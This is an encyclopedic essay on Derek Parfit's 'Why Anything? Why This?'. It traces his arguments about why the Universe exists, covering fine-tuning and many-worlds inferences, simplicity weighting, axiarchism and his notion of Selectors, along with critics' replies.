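# Derek Parfit on why anything exists and why this world does

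## The essay and its two questions

*Why Anything? Why This?* is an essay by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) about why there is a universe at all and why it is the way it is. The London Review of Books printed it in two instalments, on 22 January and 5 February 1998. Parfit argues that reality may be as it is because that way of being has some special feature, such as being the best or fullest way for things to be, or having the most elegant laws. This differs from the usual responses, which are to look for a cause, such as God or some physical process, or to conclude that there is no answer. He does not claim to know that any explanation of this kind is true, but he argues that several make sense, so nobody is entitled to assume that the existence of the universe has no explanation.

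Parfit is best known for other work. Dancy (2020), in *Derek Parfit*, a memoir for the British Academy, ranks him, after the publication of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a book about rationality, personal identity and future generations, among the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time. But he also thought about why the universe exists for at least twenty years. He first published on it in a short piece in the Harvard Review of Philosophy, *Why Does the Universe Exist?* (1991). That piece already raises the two questions and considers the idea that things might exist because they ought to, but it doesn't use the word "Selector", which is central to the later essay. A more substantial article, *The Puzzle of Reality* (1992), followed in the Times Literary Supplement. The anthology *Metaphysics: The Big Questions* reprinted it with a reply by the philosopher of religion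 Richard Swinburne, *Response to Derek Parfit* (1998).

After the London Review version, Parfit included the essay as Appendix D in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), an odd place for it, since the book is a very long work on ethics. The book's reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews saw no obvious reason for 26 pages on the universe, though he noticed that they keep returning to the idea of progress in philosophy. Parfit may once have planned to put such material in a different book. Dancy reports that in 1996 Parfit offered Oxford University Press five books, the last to be called *Truth, Evil and the Sublime*, which he said was too remote to talk about. In the essay, Parfit calls the question of why there is anything "sublime".

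In the last footnote of the typescript of *Why Anything?*, Parfit names his two main sources as John Leslie's *Value and Existence* (1979) and Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Roberts (2014), in *Axiarchism and Selectors*, describes Leslie as the leading living exponent of axiarchism, the view that the world exists because it is good that it should. Parfit had already cited Nozick's book in 1991 for the suggestion that all possible universes are actual. He also acknowledges Swinburne's *The Existence of God*, John Mackie's *The Miracle of Theism*, an article by Peter Unger and some unpublished work by Stephen Grover.

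### Why no cause can answer them

Parfit uses "the Universe" to mean everything that ever exists, not only what came out of our Big Bang. His first question is why there is a Universe at all. There might have been no living beings, stars or atoms, and no space or time. His second question is why this Universe exists, when things could have been different in countless ways.

An answer to one of these questions need not answer the other. A proof that something had to exist would explain why there is a Universe, but not why it contains earthworms and galaxies. Conversely, Parfit pointed out in 1991 that if every possible universe existed, we could not ask why this one had been picked out, but we could still ask why anything exists.

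Both questions sound like requests for a cause. Some supporters of the Steady State Theory, a twentieth-century cosmology in which the Universe has no beginning, thought that if every event was caused by an earlier one, this left nothing for a Creator to explain. Parfit replies that an infinite series of events cannot explain itself, because we can ask why that series occurred and not another, or none. Suppose the Universe consists of one ball that has been bouncing on one floor forever, always to a height of one metre. Each bounce explains the next, but we have to take the height of the previous bounce for granted each time. However far back we go, we never learn why the height is one metre and not two, or why there is a ball. Someone who insists that the series needs no explanation once each of its members has one must deny that there is a real question here, though there certainly seems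 to be one.

Another possibility is that nothing came before the Big Bang. Some physicists have suggested that the first event was a random quantum fluctuation in a vacuum, and that the Universe therefore came from nothing. Parfit objects that what physicists call a vacuum is not nothing. It exists and has certain potentialities and not others, and we can ask why. He borrows Stephen Hawking's question: "What breathes fire into the equations?" In the 1991 piece, Parfit granted that a causal law might let something arise from nothing, but argued that there could be no causal explanation of why that law held.

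God cannot be the cause of the whole Universe either. Even if God made everything else, God exists and so is part of the Universe in Parfit's sense. Nothing else could have caused God to exist, and God could not have done so either, since a being that does not yet exist cannot do anything. Some theists argue that whatever exists must have a cause, so there must be a First Cause. Parfit endorses Schopenhauer's objection that they abandon this premise once they reach their conclusion.

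All three cases fail because a cause has to exist in order to cause anything, and whatever exists is already part of what we were trying to explain. Causes connect one part of reality with another. This argument depends on the wide meaning of "Universe", and it is not a criticism of physics. A cosmologist who traces everything we can observe to a fluctuation in a vacuum may be entirely right about where it came from, but that answers a narrower question.

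### Whether the questions make sense

Parfit rejects two inferences about these questions. Many people infer from the lack of causal answers that the questions have no answers. Some of them then infer that the questions are senseless, following Wittgenstein's remark that there is a question only where there is an answer. Parfit thinks a question without an answer could still make sense and would still be worth considering. He also holds that not every answer is causal. We can explain why 9 is divisible by 3, or why there are no spherical cubes, by pointing out that no alternative is conceivable, without mentioning a cause. He adds that even a partial answer would be progress, since something can remain inexplicable and yet become less baffling.

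Haim Gaifman of Columbia University, in a letter of April 1998 about Parfit's second instalment, warned that "explanation" covers loosely related things, from explanations in physics and mathematics to mere clarifications, and that it is risky to treat them as species of one kind. The warning is fair, because arithmetic shows only that some "why" questions have non-causal answers. Parfit still has to make it plausible that a question about what exists can have one.

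The quickest way to explain why anything exists would be to treat existence as logically necessary, like a truth of arithmetic. On this view, to deny that God, or the Universe, exists is to contradict oneself, like saying that there is a spherical cube. Some people go further and hold that there is only one coherent way for reality to be. Parfit mentions Einstein's suggestion that God might have had no choice in creating the world. If that were right, everything might have an explanation, because nothing could have been otherwise.

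Parfit rejects this in one sentence, "for reasons that have been often given", and in 1991 he likewise mentioned only well-known objections. The familiar one is that we can deny the existence of any particular thing, God included, without contradicting ourselves. This does not yet show that there could have been nothing, because it might be that any one thing could have been absent but not all of them together. Parfit only asks us to imagine that all that ever existed was a single atom, and then that this atom never existed either. Philosophers have developed the same idea into the subtraction argument. There could have been finitely many things; any one of them might not have existed; taking one away does not bring another into being; so, if we continue, there could have been none. Anyone who thinks that there had to be something must reject one of these premises. The matter deserves more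 than one sentence, since Parfit's first question would have a very short answer if nothingness were impossible. But the premises are hard to fault, and most of the philosophers who argue with him about this essay accept that there could have been nothing.

### Local and cosmic possibilities

Parfit distinguishes local possibilities, which are ways that some part of reality might be, from cosmic possibilities, which are ways that the whole of reality might be. He calls such a part of reality a local world. The cosmos we observe is one local world, and its existence doesn't settle whether there are others.

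In a simple example, only two local worlds, A and B, are possible. Reality could then take four forms: neither world exists, only A exists, only B exists, or both exist. These are the cosmic possibilities. Exactly one must be actual, because they cover every case and each rules out the others. "A exists" is not a cosmic possibility, because it is true in two of the four cases. Someone who learned that A exists would know something about reality, but not what the whole of it is like. Similarly, we know that our own world exists, but not what the rest of reality is like.

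In *The Presumption of Nothingness*, Carlson and Olsson (2001) put the idea in general form. Each subset of the set of possible worlds, including the empty subset, seems to correspond to one way for the whole of reality to be. So *n* possible local worlds give 2ⁿ cosmic possibilities. Ten worlds give 1,024, of which one contains no worlds, one contains all ten, and 1,022 contain some but not all.

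Parfit calls the two extremes the Null Possibility, in which nothing ever exists, and the All Worlds Hypothesis, on which every possible local world exists. The All Worlds Hypothesis may seem contradictory, since Napoleon was born on Corsica in some possible worlds and not in others. Carlson and Olsson, following the philosopher David Lewis, answer that each world's Napoleon is a different man, so no one person both was and was not born there.

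The Many Worlds Hypothesis falls between these extremes. Parfit uses the name for the view that there are many worlds with our fundamental laws but different initial conditions or constants. He distinguishes these from the many worlds that some physicists invoke to make sense of quantum mechanics. The example can be extended by supposing that A and B share our laws and adding a third possible world, C, with quite different laws. A reality with A and B but not C then illustrates the Many Worlds Hypothesis on a small scale, and a reality with all three illustrates the All Worlds Hypothesis. Parfit uses the Many Worlds Hypothesis mainly to explain fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life needs initial conditions within a very narrow range.

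### Which possibility would puzzle us least

We can now ask which cosmic possibility is actual, and why. Parfit thinks the two questions bear on each other, because if one possibility would leave less unexplained than another, we have some reason to believe it is the actual one. So he looks for the possibility that would be least puzzling.

Parfit thinks there would have been something to explain even under the Null Possibility, in which nothing ever exists, though some people have denied this. There would still have been truths, such as the truth that there were no stars or atoms. We can explain why there would have been no spherical cubes, since they are impossible. Stars are possible, so it would have been fair to ask why there were none.

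Parfit claims that the Null Possibility would have needed the least explanation. It is the simplest possibility, as Leibniz had observed, and the least arbitrary. It is also the easiest to understand, because if nothing exists, nothing needs a cause. Carlson and Olsson expand on the first two points. An empty reality is the simplest whether we count worlds or kinds of world, because it has none of either. It is the least arbitrary because it has no features about which we could ask "why this and not that?", whereas our world has four basic forces and might have had two or ten.

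The Null Possibility ranks first, but we know it is false, so this sort of ranking can settle little. Parfit returns at the end of the essay to the separate question of whether we should be surprised that the Null Possibility is false.

He ranks the All Worlds Hypothesis second, more tentatively. However many worlds exist, we can ask why there are that many. After "none", the least arbitrary answer seems to be "all", because every possibility in between raises a further question. If ours is the only world, we can ask why this one exists rather than any other that might have. If there are many worlds with our laws, we can ask why just these exist, with these laws. If all possible worlds exist, there is no selection to ask about.

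One might object that the All Worlds Hypothesis does not explain why our world is as it is. Parfit replies that if all worlds exist, each is as it is in the way that each number is as it is, and we cannot sensibly ask why 9 is 9. "Why does this world exist?" normally means "why does this one exist when others do not?", but on this hypothesis every world exists. The only question left is why this world is this world. Parfit is right that this is not a good question, and he says the same of "why are we who we are?" and "why is it now the time that it is?" But we can sensibly ask whether, if all worlds exist, we should have expected to find ourselves in a world with features like ours. Parfit himself later uses this question to argue against the hypothesis.

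Parfit gives three reasons for ranking "all" below "none". There may be no sharp line between possible and impossible worlds; we have no clear test for when two worlds are of the same kind; and if there are infinitely many kinds, we can still ask how large that infinity is, since some infinities are larger than others. Carlson and Olsson are not persuaded by the first two. They argue that the Null Possibility is the one in which no possible world exists, so any obscurity in the notion of a possible world should affect it too. This does not seem to follow. If the line between possible and impossible worlds is blurred, it is unclear what would exist if every possible world did, but it is still clear that an empty reality would contain nothing.

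Their own reason for the same ranking is stronger. If a world can have exact duplicates, "all possible worlds" does not specify how many copies of each there are. To avoid arbitrariness, we should include the same number of copies of every type of world, and for any given type we should include either all the possible copies or none. We cannot include them all, because in set theory every infinite number has a greater one. Only zero copies of every type meets both demands, and that is the Null Possibility.

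None of this explains why one cosmic possibility is actual rather than another. On what Parfit calls the Brute Fact View, reality merely happens to be as it is, with no explanation. The alternative is that there is a Selector, a feature of one cosmic possibility that explains why that possibility, and no other, is actual.

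## Fine-tuning, many worlds and simple laws

Parfit arrives at the idea of Selectors through fine-tuning. In the first instalment in the London Review of Books, he reports the claim that fewer than one in a billion billion of the possible initial conditions of the Big Bang would have allowed for life. He says he is assuming this figure, which he does not defend, and asks what would follow. Hawking had given a similar figure. Fumagalli quotes him in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* (2025) as saying that the universe would have collapsed long ago if, one second after the Big Bang, it had been expanding more slowly by even one part in a hundred thousand million million.

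### The telescope and the lotteries

Some people reply that there had to be some initial conditions, and that the actual ones were as likely as any others. Parfit answers by imagining a radio telescope that picks up random waves from most parts of the sky, but picks up pulses from one direction that match the first ten thousand digits of π in binary. That sequence is no less likely than any other of the same length, but we would be almost certain that some intelligence had produced it.

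Parfit makes the same point with two lotteries. In the first, a thousand people face death and a lottery picks the one who will live. If you win, you are very lucky, but someone had to win. In the second, your jailer will shoot you unless he draws the longest of a thousand straws, and he draws it. Parfit thinks you could be almost certain that the second draw was rigged.

Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how strong this suspicion should be. Suppose you start with a 1% probability that the gaoler has rigged the draw to save you. If he has, he will certainly pick the long straw. If he hasn't, the chance is one in a thousand. Once he picks it, the probability that he rigged the draw is

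0.01 × 1 ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

So the probability of cheating rises from 1% to about 91%. Now suppose the first lottery also has a 1% chance of cheating, but you have no reason to think that a cheat would favour you over the others. Your chance of winning is then one in a thousand whether or not anyone cheated, so your win is no evidence of cheating and the probability stays at 1%.

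Parfit thinks the Big Bang was like the second lottery. Some object that life is special only to us. He replies that an earthworm's brain is more complicated than a lifeless galaxy, and that most other initial conditions would have ruled out even stars. Others object that we cannot talk of probabilities when there is only one Universe. Parfit concedes that such judgments would be implausible if we were considering all conceivable universes. But he is asking only what would have happened with the same laws and different initial conditions, and physicists can work out what proportion of those conditions allows for life. He adds that if the life-allowing conditions were far more likely than the rest, it was no coincidence that they obtained, though an impersonal force or law, rather than a being, might have made them likely.

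### Two letters to the editor

Parfit argued that even atheists should prefer God to coincidence, since the probability that God exists cannot be as low as one in a billion billion. In a letter to the *London Review of Books* (1998), William Flesch of Brandeis University replied that the probability that cosmologists have made a mistake is far higher than one in a billion billion.

He is right, and the effect is large. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the cosmologists are badly wrong, and that if they are, a single Big Bang had an even chance of allowing for life. Then the probability of life on the coincidence view is at least 5%, however small the cosmologists' own estimate is. A hypothesis that guaranteed life would become about 20 times more likely relative to coincidence, rather than a billion billion times. Someone who had given God a probability of one in a thousand would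 raise it to about 2%.

Parfit's own example may even be a case of what Flesch had in mind. Physicists have tried to remove the worry about instant collapse or runaway expansion with inflation, the theory that the early universe went through a burst of exponential growth. Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, allows that inflation may deal with this sort of fine-tuning. But other cases remain, such as the strong nuclear force, which Goff (2018) discusses in *Did the universe design itself?*. The force has a value of 0.007, a pure number giving the fraction of its mass that hydrogen releases as energy when it fuses into helium. At 0.006 or less, there would have been only hydrogen, and at 0.008 or more, all the hydrogen would have fused into heavier elements. Fumagalli reports that some critics attribute various alleged cases to calculation errors, but that most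 writers, including many opponents of fine-tuning arguments, think several survive. So Flesch's letter removes the astronomical odds but leaves a more modest puzzle. It does not affect Parfit's conditional claim that if the figure is right, there is something to explain.

In a letter, Haim Gaifman challenged the lottery examples. He imagined a third lottery, in which an official works down an alphabetical list of the thousand people, drawing a straw for each until the long one comes up, and that person lives. You are first on the list, and the first draw succeeds. Physically, the same thing happened in the second lottery, where you also survived because a single draw produced the long straw. The only difference is that the official would have kept drawing if you had lost. Gaifman asked why an intention that nobody had to carry out should decide whether your survival needs explaining.

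Gaifman is right that the intention did not cause the result, but it can still affect what the result is evidence for, because it affects what a cheat might have done. Anyone who rigged the second lottery to save a life had to save yours, whereas someone who rigged the third could have saved any of a thousand people. Your win in the third is therefore no evidence of cheating, unless you have some reason to think you were the favourite. If you know that the official wanted to get home early, you should be more suspicious.

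This answer still gives him part of what he wanted, since it means that no event needs explaining simply because of what it is like in itself. Whether an event needs explaining depends on which rival hypotheses there are and how plausible they were beforehand. Fumagalli's example of a monkey that types out the first canto of Dante's *Inferno* works the same way. Every string of 5,020 letters is equally improbable, but we can easily think of an explanation for this one, such as human trickery, that makes it much less improbable. We know a good deal about tricksters and gaolers but much less about what might fix the initial conditions of a Big Bang, and to that extent Parfit's analogies make his case look stronger than it is.

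### Why Parfit prefers many worlds to God

If coincidence is hard to believe, the two obvious alternatives are that God chose to make life possible or that there have been many Big Bangs with different initial conditions. Parfit compares the second with what we think about planets. Life on Earth needs conditions close to just right, but we don't infer that someone arranged them, because there are many planets and we were bound to live on a suitable one.

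One objection is that we can have no evidence for worlds that cannot affect ours. Parfit replies that we have a reason to believe in them, because they would explain an otherwise puzzling feature of our world. He adds that many Big Bangs would be no more mysterious than one, since most kinds of thing have many instances.

Parfit prefers the many-worlds hypothesis partly because it is more cautious, claiming only that there is more of the kind of reality we already observe. Goff distinguishes between having few things in a theory and having few kinds of thing. Many worlds add a great many things, but God adds a new kind of being, and philosophers usually consider that worse. Parfit grants that some theists have claimed that God is the simpler hypothesis. His main objection is that God leaves other things harder to explain. Many possible worlds would have contained life, and it is hard to see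 why God would have chosen this one, with so much apparently pointless suffering.

### The inverse gambler's fallacy

Parfit illustrates the Many Worlds Hypothesis by changing his second lottery so that the gaoler draws many times. Picking the longest straw once is then no great surprise. If he makes a thousand draws, putting the straw back each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But any particular draw still has only a one in a thousand chance of success.

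The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that inferences to many universes overlook this. He compared them to the reasoning of someone who walks into a casino, sees a player roll a double six, and concludes that the player has been rolling for a long time. Hacking called this the inverse gambler's fallacy. He was criticizing a theory in which universes follow one another in a series. White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, extended the objection to every version of the inference and named Parfit among those who make it.

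In Goff's account of White's argument, whether our evidence supports the existence of many universes depends on how we state it. Many universes would make it more likely that some universe allows for life, but not that *this* universe does, because the others have no effect on how ours turned out. We know the more specific fact, that this universe allows for life, and White says we may not set it aside in favour of the vaguer one.

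Parfit's revised lottery obscures the problem with inferring many worlds from fine-tuning. His gaoler makes all the draws for one prisoner, who lives if any draw succeeds. Many worlds are more like a thousand prisoners, each of whom gets a single draw. White would say that if your gaoler picks the long straw, that gives you no reason to think there were other prisoners.

John Leslie and P. J. McGrath replied to Hacking in 1988 that he had left out an observation selection effect, since we could not have observed a universe without life. In McGrath's example, Jane sleeps while an unknown number of players each roll two dice once, and she is woken only if someone rolls a double six. When she wakes, she can reasonably infer that there were several players. White changed the story so that each sleeper has her own partner and wakes only if that partner rolls a double six, in which case Jane can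 infer nothing about other players. Goff adds a version in which Jane does not exist before the dice are rolled, just as we did not exist before the Big Bang. A doctor rolls dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg she comes from, and her existence is no evidence that other doctors have done the same.

Both sides can accept all these verdicts, but they disagree about which Jane we resemble. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, argue that trading analogies will not settle this, and that we need a general account of evidence about our own place in the world. They find that, on all the leading accounts, fine-tuned life in our universe supports a multiverse, at least in a suitably idealised setting. They also prove two theorems showing that any rule for revising beliefs will have this result if it meets a few reasonable conditions.

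A small example shows how such agreement can arise. Suppose there is one universe on one hypothesis and a thousand on another, each universe has a one in a thousand chance of containing life, and each universe with life contains one observer. The probability that at least one observer has your evidence is 0.1% on the first hypothesis and about 63% on the second, so your evidence favours the thousand universes by a factor of about 632. If we instead compare the expected number of such observers, which is 0.001 on the first and 1 on the second, the factor is 1,000. White's reasoning gives a factor of 1, because it treats this universe as if it had been picked out before anyone knew whether it would contain an observer. That seems to be the weak point in the charge against Parfit, since nothing marked out a universe as ours before we existed, whereas prisoners have names before the straws are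 drawn.

Goff defends the charge on other grounds. Some critics of the charge suggest that our universe could not have had different constants, so the existence of more universes makes it more likely that ours exists. Goff answers that, on the best-known scientific version of the multiverse, our universe is a region of space that stopped inflating, and random processes in that region might have given it different constants. This is a good answer to those critics, but the case from self-locating evidence doesn't depend on their claim.

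Parfit's inference now has a more systematic defence than it had in 1998, but it was still disputed in 2025 and 2026. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects the view that our existence cannot be evidence for anything because we already know about it. Our existence is evidence, for instance, that no asteroid wiped out all life a million years ago. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that there is a selection effect but denies that this automatically dissolves the question. It also points out that the argument, even if it succeeds, does not favour one kind of many-trial hypothesis over the others. Physicists are divided too. In the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), 33% said that the constants are brute facts or need no further explanation, and 24% chose selection in a multiverse.

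### What many worlds cannot explain

In the second instalment in the London Review of Books, Parfit argues that this kind of explanation has a limit. The existence of many worlds can explain why ours allows for life, because we could not have found ourselves in one that didn't. But our world might have another special feature that we were not bound to observe. If there are enough worlds, a few will have that feature, but this does not explain why ours is one of them.

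Parfit's two possible examples are being wholly governed by laws and having very simple laws. Life does not seem to need either. A world in which the laws occasionally failed in some distant galaxy could contain people just like us. Every wholly lawful world has countless variants in which the laws sometimes fail, and there are far more complicated laws than simple ones. So if all possible worlds exist, we should not expect ours to have these features. We should not expect them on the Brute Fact View either, since a reality picked at random would probably lack them. If physicists discovered that our world does have them, Parfit says, we would have some reason to reject both views and to think that these features are partial Selectors, which help to explain why reality is as it is.

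The many worlds of physics face a similar problem. Goff cites a calculation by Roger Penrose about the kind of multiverse that physicists favour most. For each observer who sees an orderly universe as large as ours, 10 to the power of 10¹²³ observers would see one a tenth of the size. Our surroundings are much more orderly than observers need. The cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion of space, raises a less extreme version of the problem. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (2024) uses a simple multiverse model in which the number of observers depends on how efficiently stars form. In this model, a typical observer would see a vastly greater value than we do. More elaborate models might do better, but the fact that we exist is not enough to explain what we see.

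Parfit faces a difficulty in saying that complicated worlds outnumber simple ones, because counting can't compare them if there are infinitely many of both. *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025) notes that we cannot even say precisely how likely our own pocket of a physical multiverse is. The range of all possible worlds is much wider, and Parfit had conceded that statistical judgments about all conceivable universes are implausible. He does hold that some ways for reality to be are intrinsically more likely than others. For example, he says a lifeless universe of spherical iron stars is more likely than one whose stars are shaped like Queen Victoria. If so, a defender of the All Worlds Hypothesis can ask why all worlds should count equally.

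### Giving simpler worlds more weight

The best reply to the argument from simple laws is that all possible worlds exist but the simpler ones carry more weight, so we should expect to find ourselves in one of those. The theory of computation offers a way to make this precise. If the shortest program that would generate a world is *k* binary digits long, that world has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, which is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each digit. The weights add up to no more than 1 if no complete program is the beginning of another.

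Suppose a law could fail at any one of 2²⁰ (about a million) places. If we count worlds equally, those with one failure outnumber the wholly lawful world by about a million to one. If we instead weight worlds by the length of the program needed to specify them, each failure adds to that length. It takes 20 binary digits to say where the failure occurs, and perhaps another 10 to say that there is one and what happens instead. Each faulty world therefore has 2⁻³⁰ of the lawful world's weight. Since there are 2²⁰ faulty worlds, the lawful world outweighs all of them together by about a thousand to one, and Parfit's argument against the All Worlds Hypothesis fails on this weighting.

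This weight might mean that reality contains more copies of simpler worlds. In that case "every world exists" no longer fully describes reality, and we can ask why the copies are distributed in this way. If simpler worlds have more copies because they are simpler, simplicity is a partial Selector after all. Alternatively, the weight might only measure how confident we should be that we live in one world rather than another. This interpretation doesn't involve a Selector, but it needs a justification. We normally prefer simple theories because we think they are more likely to be true, but on the All Worlds Hypothesis every consistent theory is true of some world.

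A more ingenious version tries to get the weights without favouring simplicity. In this version, every infinite string of binary digits is fed to a computer exactly once. A short program appears at the start of a larger share of these strings than a long one does, so simpler worlds are generated more often even though every string is treated alike. This is the most promising way to avoid a Selector. However, it assumes that reality consists of the outputs of programs, and it assumes a particular programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. We can ask why reality should be like that, because the view now claims that worlds are produced in one special way, rather than simply that everything possible exists.

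Parfit distinguishes Effective Selectors, which make some possibility the actual one, from Probabilistic Selectors, which only make it more likely. He thinks that on any plausible view there are some Probabilistic Selectors. If simplicity is one of them, simple laws need not be surprising even if nothing settled which possibility would be actual. This weakens his argument that such laws count against the Brute Fact View, but defenders of that view must then give up the idea that reality was picked without any bias.

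### Many worlds but not all worlds

Stephen Grover, whose unpublished work Parfit had acknowledged, thinks we should believe in many worlds but not in all possible worlds. In *Cosmological Fecundity* (1998), he argues that fine-tuning makes it too improbable that ours is the only universe and merely happens to exist. He prefers many universes to God, partly because they also explain why ours is so inhospitable. If we live here only because life is possible here, we should not expect the universe to be comfortable for us. He calls his conclusion provisional, since a later theory might show that the physical constants could not have varied independently.

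Grover thinks the reasoning that leads to many worlds counts against the further claim that every possible world exists. That claim would leave nothing arbitrary about which worlds exist, but the possibility that contains everything is among the most special of all the cosmic possibilities, so its being actual would be as great a coincidence as a single fine-tuned universe. We also cannot say that things exist by default unless something prevents them, because there might have been nothing. If nothing selects between the possibilities, the actual one is likely to be a disorderly one somewhere in the middle, with enough universes to make ours unsurprising and no more order than that.

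This is a good argument against holding that all worlds exist as a brute fact. It does not work against someone who thinks they all exist *because* that is the fullest way for reality to be, since their existence would then be no coincidence. Grover's own view also has trouble with simple laws. If the many universes all have our laws, their number does not explain why those laws are simple. If their laws vary at random, we should have expected ours to be more complicated.

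## How goodness, fullness or simplicity could select a world

In the claim that all worlds exist *because* that is the fullest way for reality to be, "because" has an unusual sense. Parfit introduces this sense through the much older idea that the Universe exists because its existence is good. He finds this idea in Plato and Plotinus and calls it the Axiarchic View. He thinks it is false, but if it makes sense, other answers of the same form may too.

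### Existing because it is good

In the London Review of Books, Parfit breaks the view into three claims:

1. One of the ways that reality might be is better than all the others.
2. Reality is in fact like that.
3. It is like that because nothing else would be as good.

Someone could accept the first two claims and put the match down to luck. What sets axiarchists apart is the "because".

John Leslie, one of Parfit's two main sources, had the idea before he went to university. In *An interview with John Leslie* (2025), by Kirk Lougheed, he recalls asking whether the need for a good world might be enough to make it exist, with no creator to act on that need. When he later read Plato, he found to his disgust that Plato seemed to have had the idea first. A dinosaur's pleasure in the sun was worth having, so there was a need for it in Leslie's sense, even though nobody had a duty to provide it.

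Parfit admits that this "because" is hard to explain. But he says that causation is mysterious too, and that we understand some non-causal uses of the word. For example, we can understand the claim that God exists because his existence is logically necessary, even if we think it false. Parfit then asks us to suppose that reality is the best it could be. Axiarchists say that this is no coincidence. That claim seems intelligible, and it might support the further claim that reality is this way because this way is best.

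Philosophy Now's *The Best Possible World But Not For Us* compares goodness explaining existence to the way a set depends on its members. The comparison doesn't help much, since a set's members must exist for the set to exist, whereas the goodness of a possibility is supposed to explain why anything exists at all.

Theistic axiarchists hold that God exists because his existence is good, and that he created everything else. Parfit replies that this makes God redundant as a creator, because if God can exist for that reason, so can the whole Universe. God might still exist, however. Mawson, in *Why is there anything at all?*, points out that if the best possible person really is possible, the Axiarchic View implies that this person exists.

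### Pointless suffering

Parfit rejects the axiarchic view because our world seems to contain much pointless suffering, and such a world cannot be part of the best possible Universe. Theists have the same problem, but some answer that God is not all-powerful, or not wholly good. Axiarchists can't give a similar answer, because on their view anything less than the best is a counterexample. Mawson's example is a headache so mild that you never mentioned it or did anything about it. Reality would seemingly have been slightly better without it. We can't prove that the headache wasn't necessary for some greater good, but Mawson finds no plausible candidate. Nagasawa, in *Personal Theism vs. A-Personal Axiarchism*, argues that axiarchists answer the problem less well than theists do, and that if they borrow the theists' answers, their view collapses into theism.

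In his 1991 article, Parfit suggested a partial answer, which he did not take up again in 1998. Perhaps every good universe exists. Reality as a whole would then be much better than it looks from here, and it might be enough if there were no injustice in the way things are here. This explains the headache rather well, because a universe just like ours but without the headache is also good and so exists too. Ours exists in addition to it, and if ours is good on balance, reality would have been worse without it.

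Puccetti (1993), in *Does the Universe exist because it ought to?*, argued against Leslie that this universe could certainly be better. In *Axiarchic Polytheism*, Steinhart replies, in the spirit of Parfit's variant, that local evils show only that ours is not the best universe. He adds in *Six Axiarchic Arguments* that there may be no best universe, since someone could always describe a better one. Axiarchists can avoid this difficulty by saying that all the worthy universes exist.

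But the variant allows any amount of suffering in a universe with enough good to outweigh it. That is little comfort to the victims, and Parfit's condition that there be no injustice here is hard to meet. The low standard also leads to a problem that Pittard, in *The Skeptical Challenge of the Theistic Multiverse*, raises about a God who creates every universe worth creating. Such a God might be justified in creating a great many deceptive universes, and we would have to ask whether ours is one of them. The same worry arises if goodness, rather than God, selects the universes.

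### From goodness to any special feature

Some axiarchists claim that anyone who rejects their view must treat the world's existence as a brute fact, because no other explanation would make sense. Parfit disagrees. Without the optimism, their view is that one cosmic possibility is actual because it has a very special feature, and that feature need not be goodness. *Beyond theism and atheism*, a 2017 survey, lists Parfit among the axiarchists, but he kept only the form of their explanation.

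His argument for this kind of explanation can be set out in steps. Call the possibility P and its special feature F.

1. P has F, and P is actual.
2. This is no coincidence. So either P has F because it is actual, or some third fact explains both, or P is actual because it has F.
3. P has F necessarily, and would have had it even if P had not been actual.
4. P is actual only contingently, since reality might have been some other way.
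5. Because P would have had F anyway, its being actual cannot explain why it has F.
6. Nor can any third fact explain both why P has F and why P is actual.
7. So P is actual because it has F.

If F is fullness, for example, the possibility that all worlds exist is the fullest, whether or not they all exist. Similarly, one of several architects' plans can be for the tallest tower even if nobody builds it.

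The exclusion of a third fact is the step most open to doubt. Such a fact could not explain why P has F, but it might explain why P is actual, and that can be enough to remove the coincidence. Suppose a machine doubles any whole number you type and prints the result. You type 7 and it prints 14. The number 14 is necessarily even, and it is no coincidence that the machine printed an even number. But it printed 14 because you typed 7, not because 14 is even.

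Nothing that exists could do what the machine does for the whole of reality, since it would be part of what we are trying to explain. But another feature of the same possibility could do it. The Null Possibility, for example, is both the simplest and the least arbitrary. If it had been actual because it was the simplest, it would have been no coincidence that reality was also the least arbitrary it could be, but non-arbitrariness would not have explained why nothing existed. Parfit seems to allow for this when he says that the Null Possibility might have been actual because of "one or more" of its special features. So the argument supports the weaker conclusion that P is actual because of F or because of something else that brings F with it.

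### Which features could be Selectors

The argument also assumes that the match is not a coincidence. In the second instalment in the London Review of Books, Parfit tests this by supposing that reality has some feature and asking whether it is easier to believe that reality merely happens to have it or that reality is as it is because of it. If the second is easier to believe, the feature is a *credible Selector*. If exactly 58 worlds existed, it would be more reasonable to think that there merely happened to be 58 than that there were 58 because 58 is the smallest number that is the sum of seven different primes (2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17). If there were no worlds, or all possible ones, it would be much harder to believe that this was by chance.

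Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there are a million possible answers to the question of how many worlds exist. You give a probability of 90% to there being no Selector, in which case all the answers are equally likely, and 2% to fullness being the Selector. If you learned that all possible worlds exist, fullness would be about 22,000 times as likely as chance (0.02 to 0.0000009). But every number has some peculiarity, as 58 does. If you spread the remaining 8% evenly over a million such peculiarities, one for each number, and then learned that there are 58 worlds, chance would be about 11 times as likely as 58's peculiarity to be the explanation. This reasoning works only if you give Selectors some probability at the start, because no evidence will change your mind if you are certain that they make no sense.

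Parfit's credible Selectors are goodness, simplicity, non-arbitrariness, fullness and the elegance of the fundamental laws, and he presumes he has overlooked others. Several fit the facts badly. Suffering is a problem for goodness. If simplicity had been the only Selector, nothing would ever have existed. The same seems true of non-arbitrariness, if Parfit is right that "none" is a less arbitrary number of worlds than "all". Non-arbitrariness could at most be a partial Selector, alongside another feature that favours there being something.

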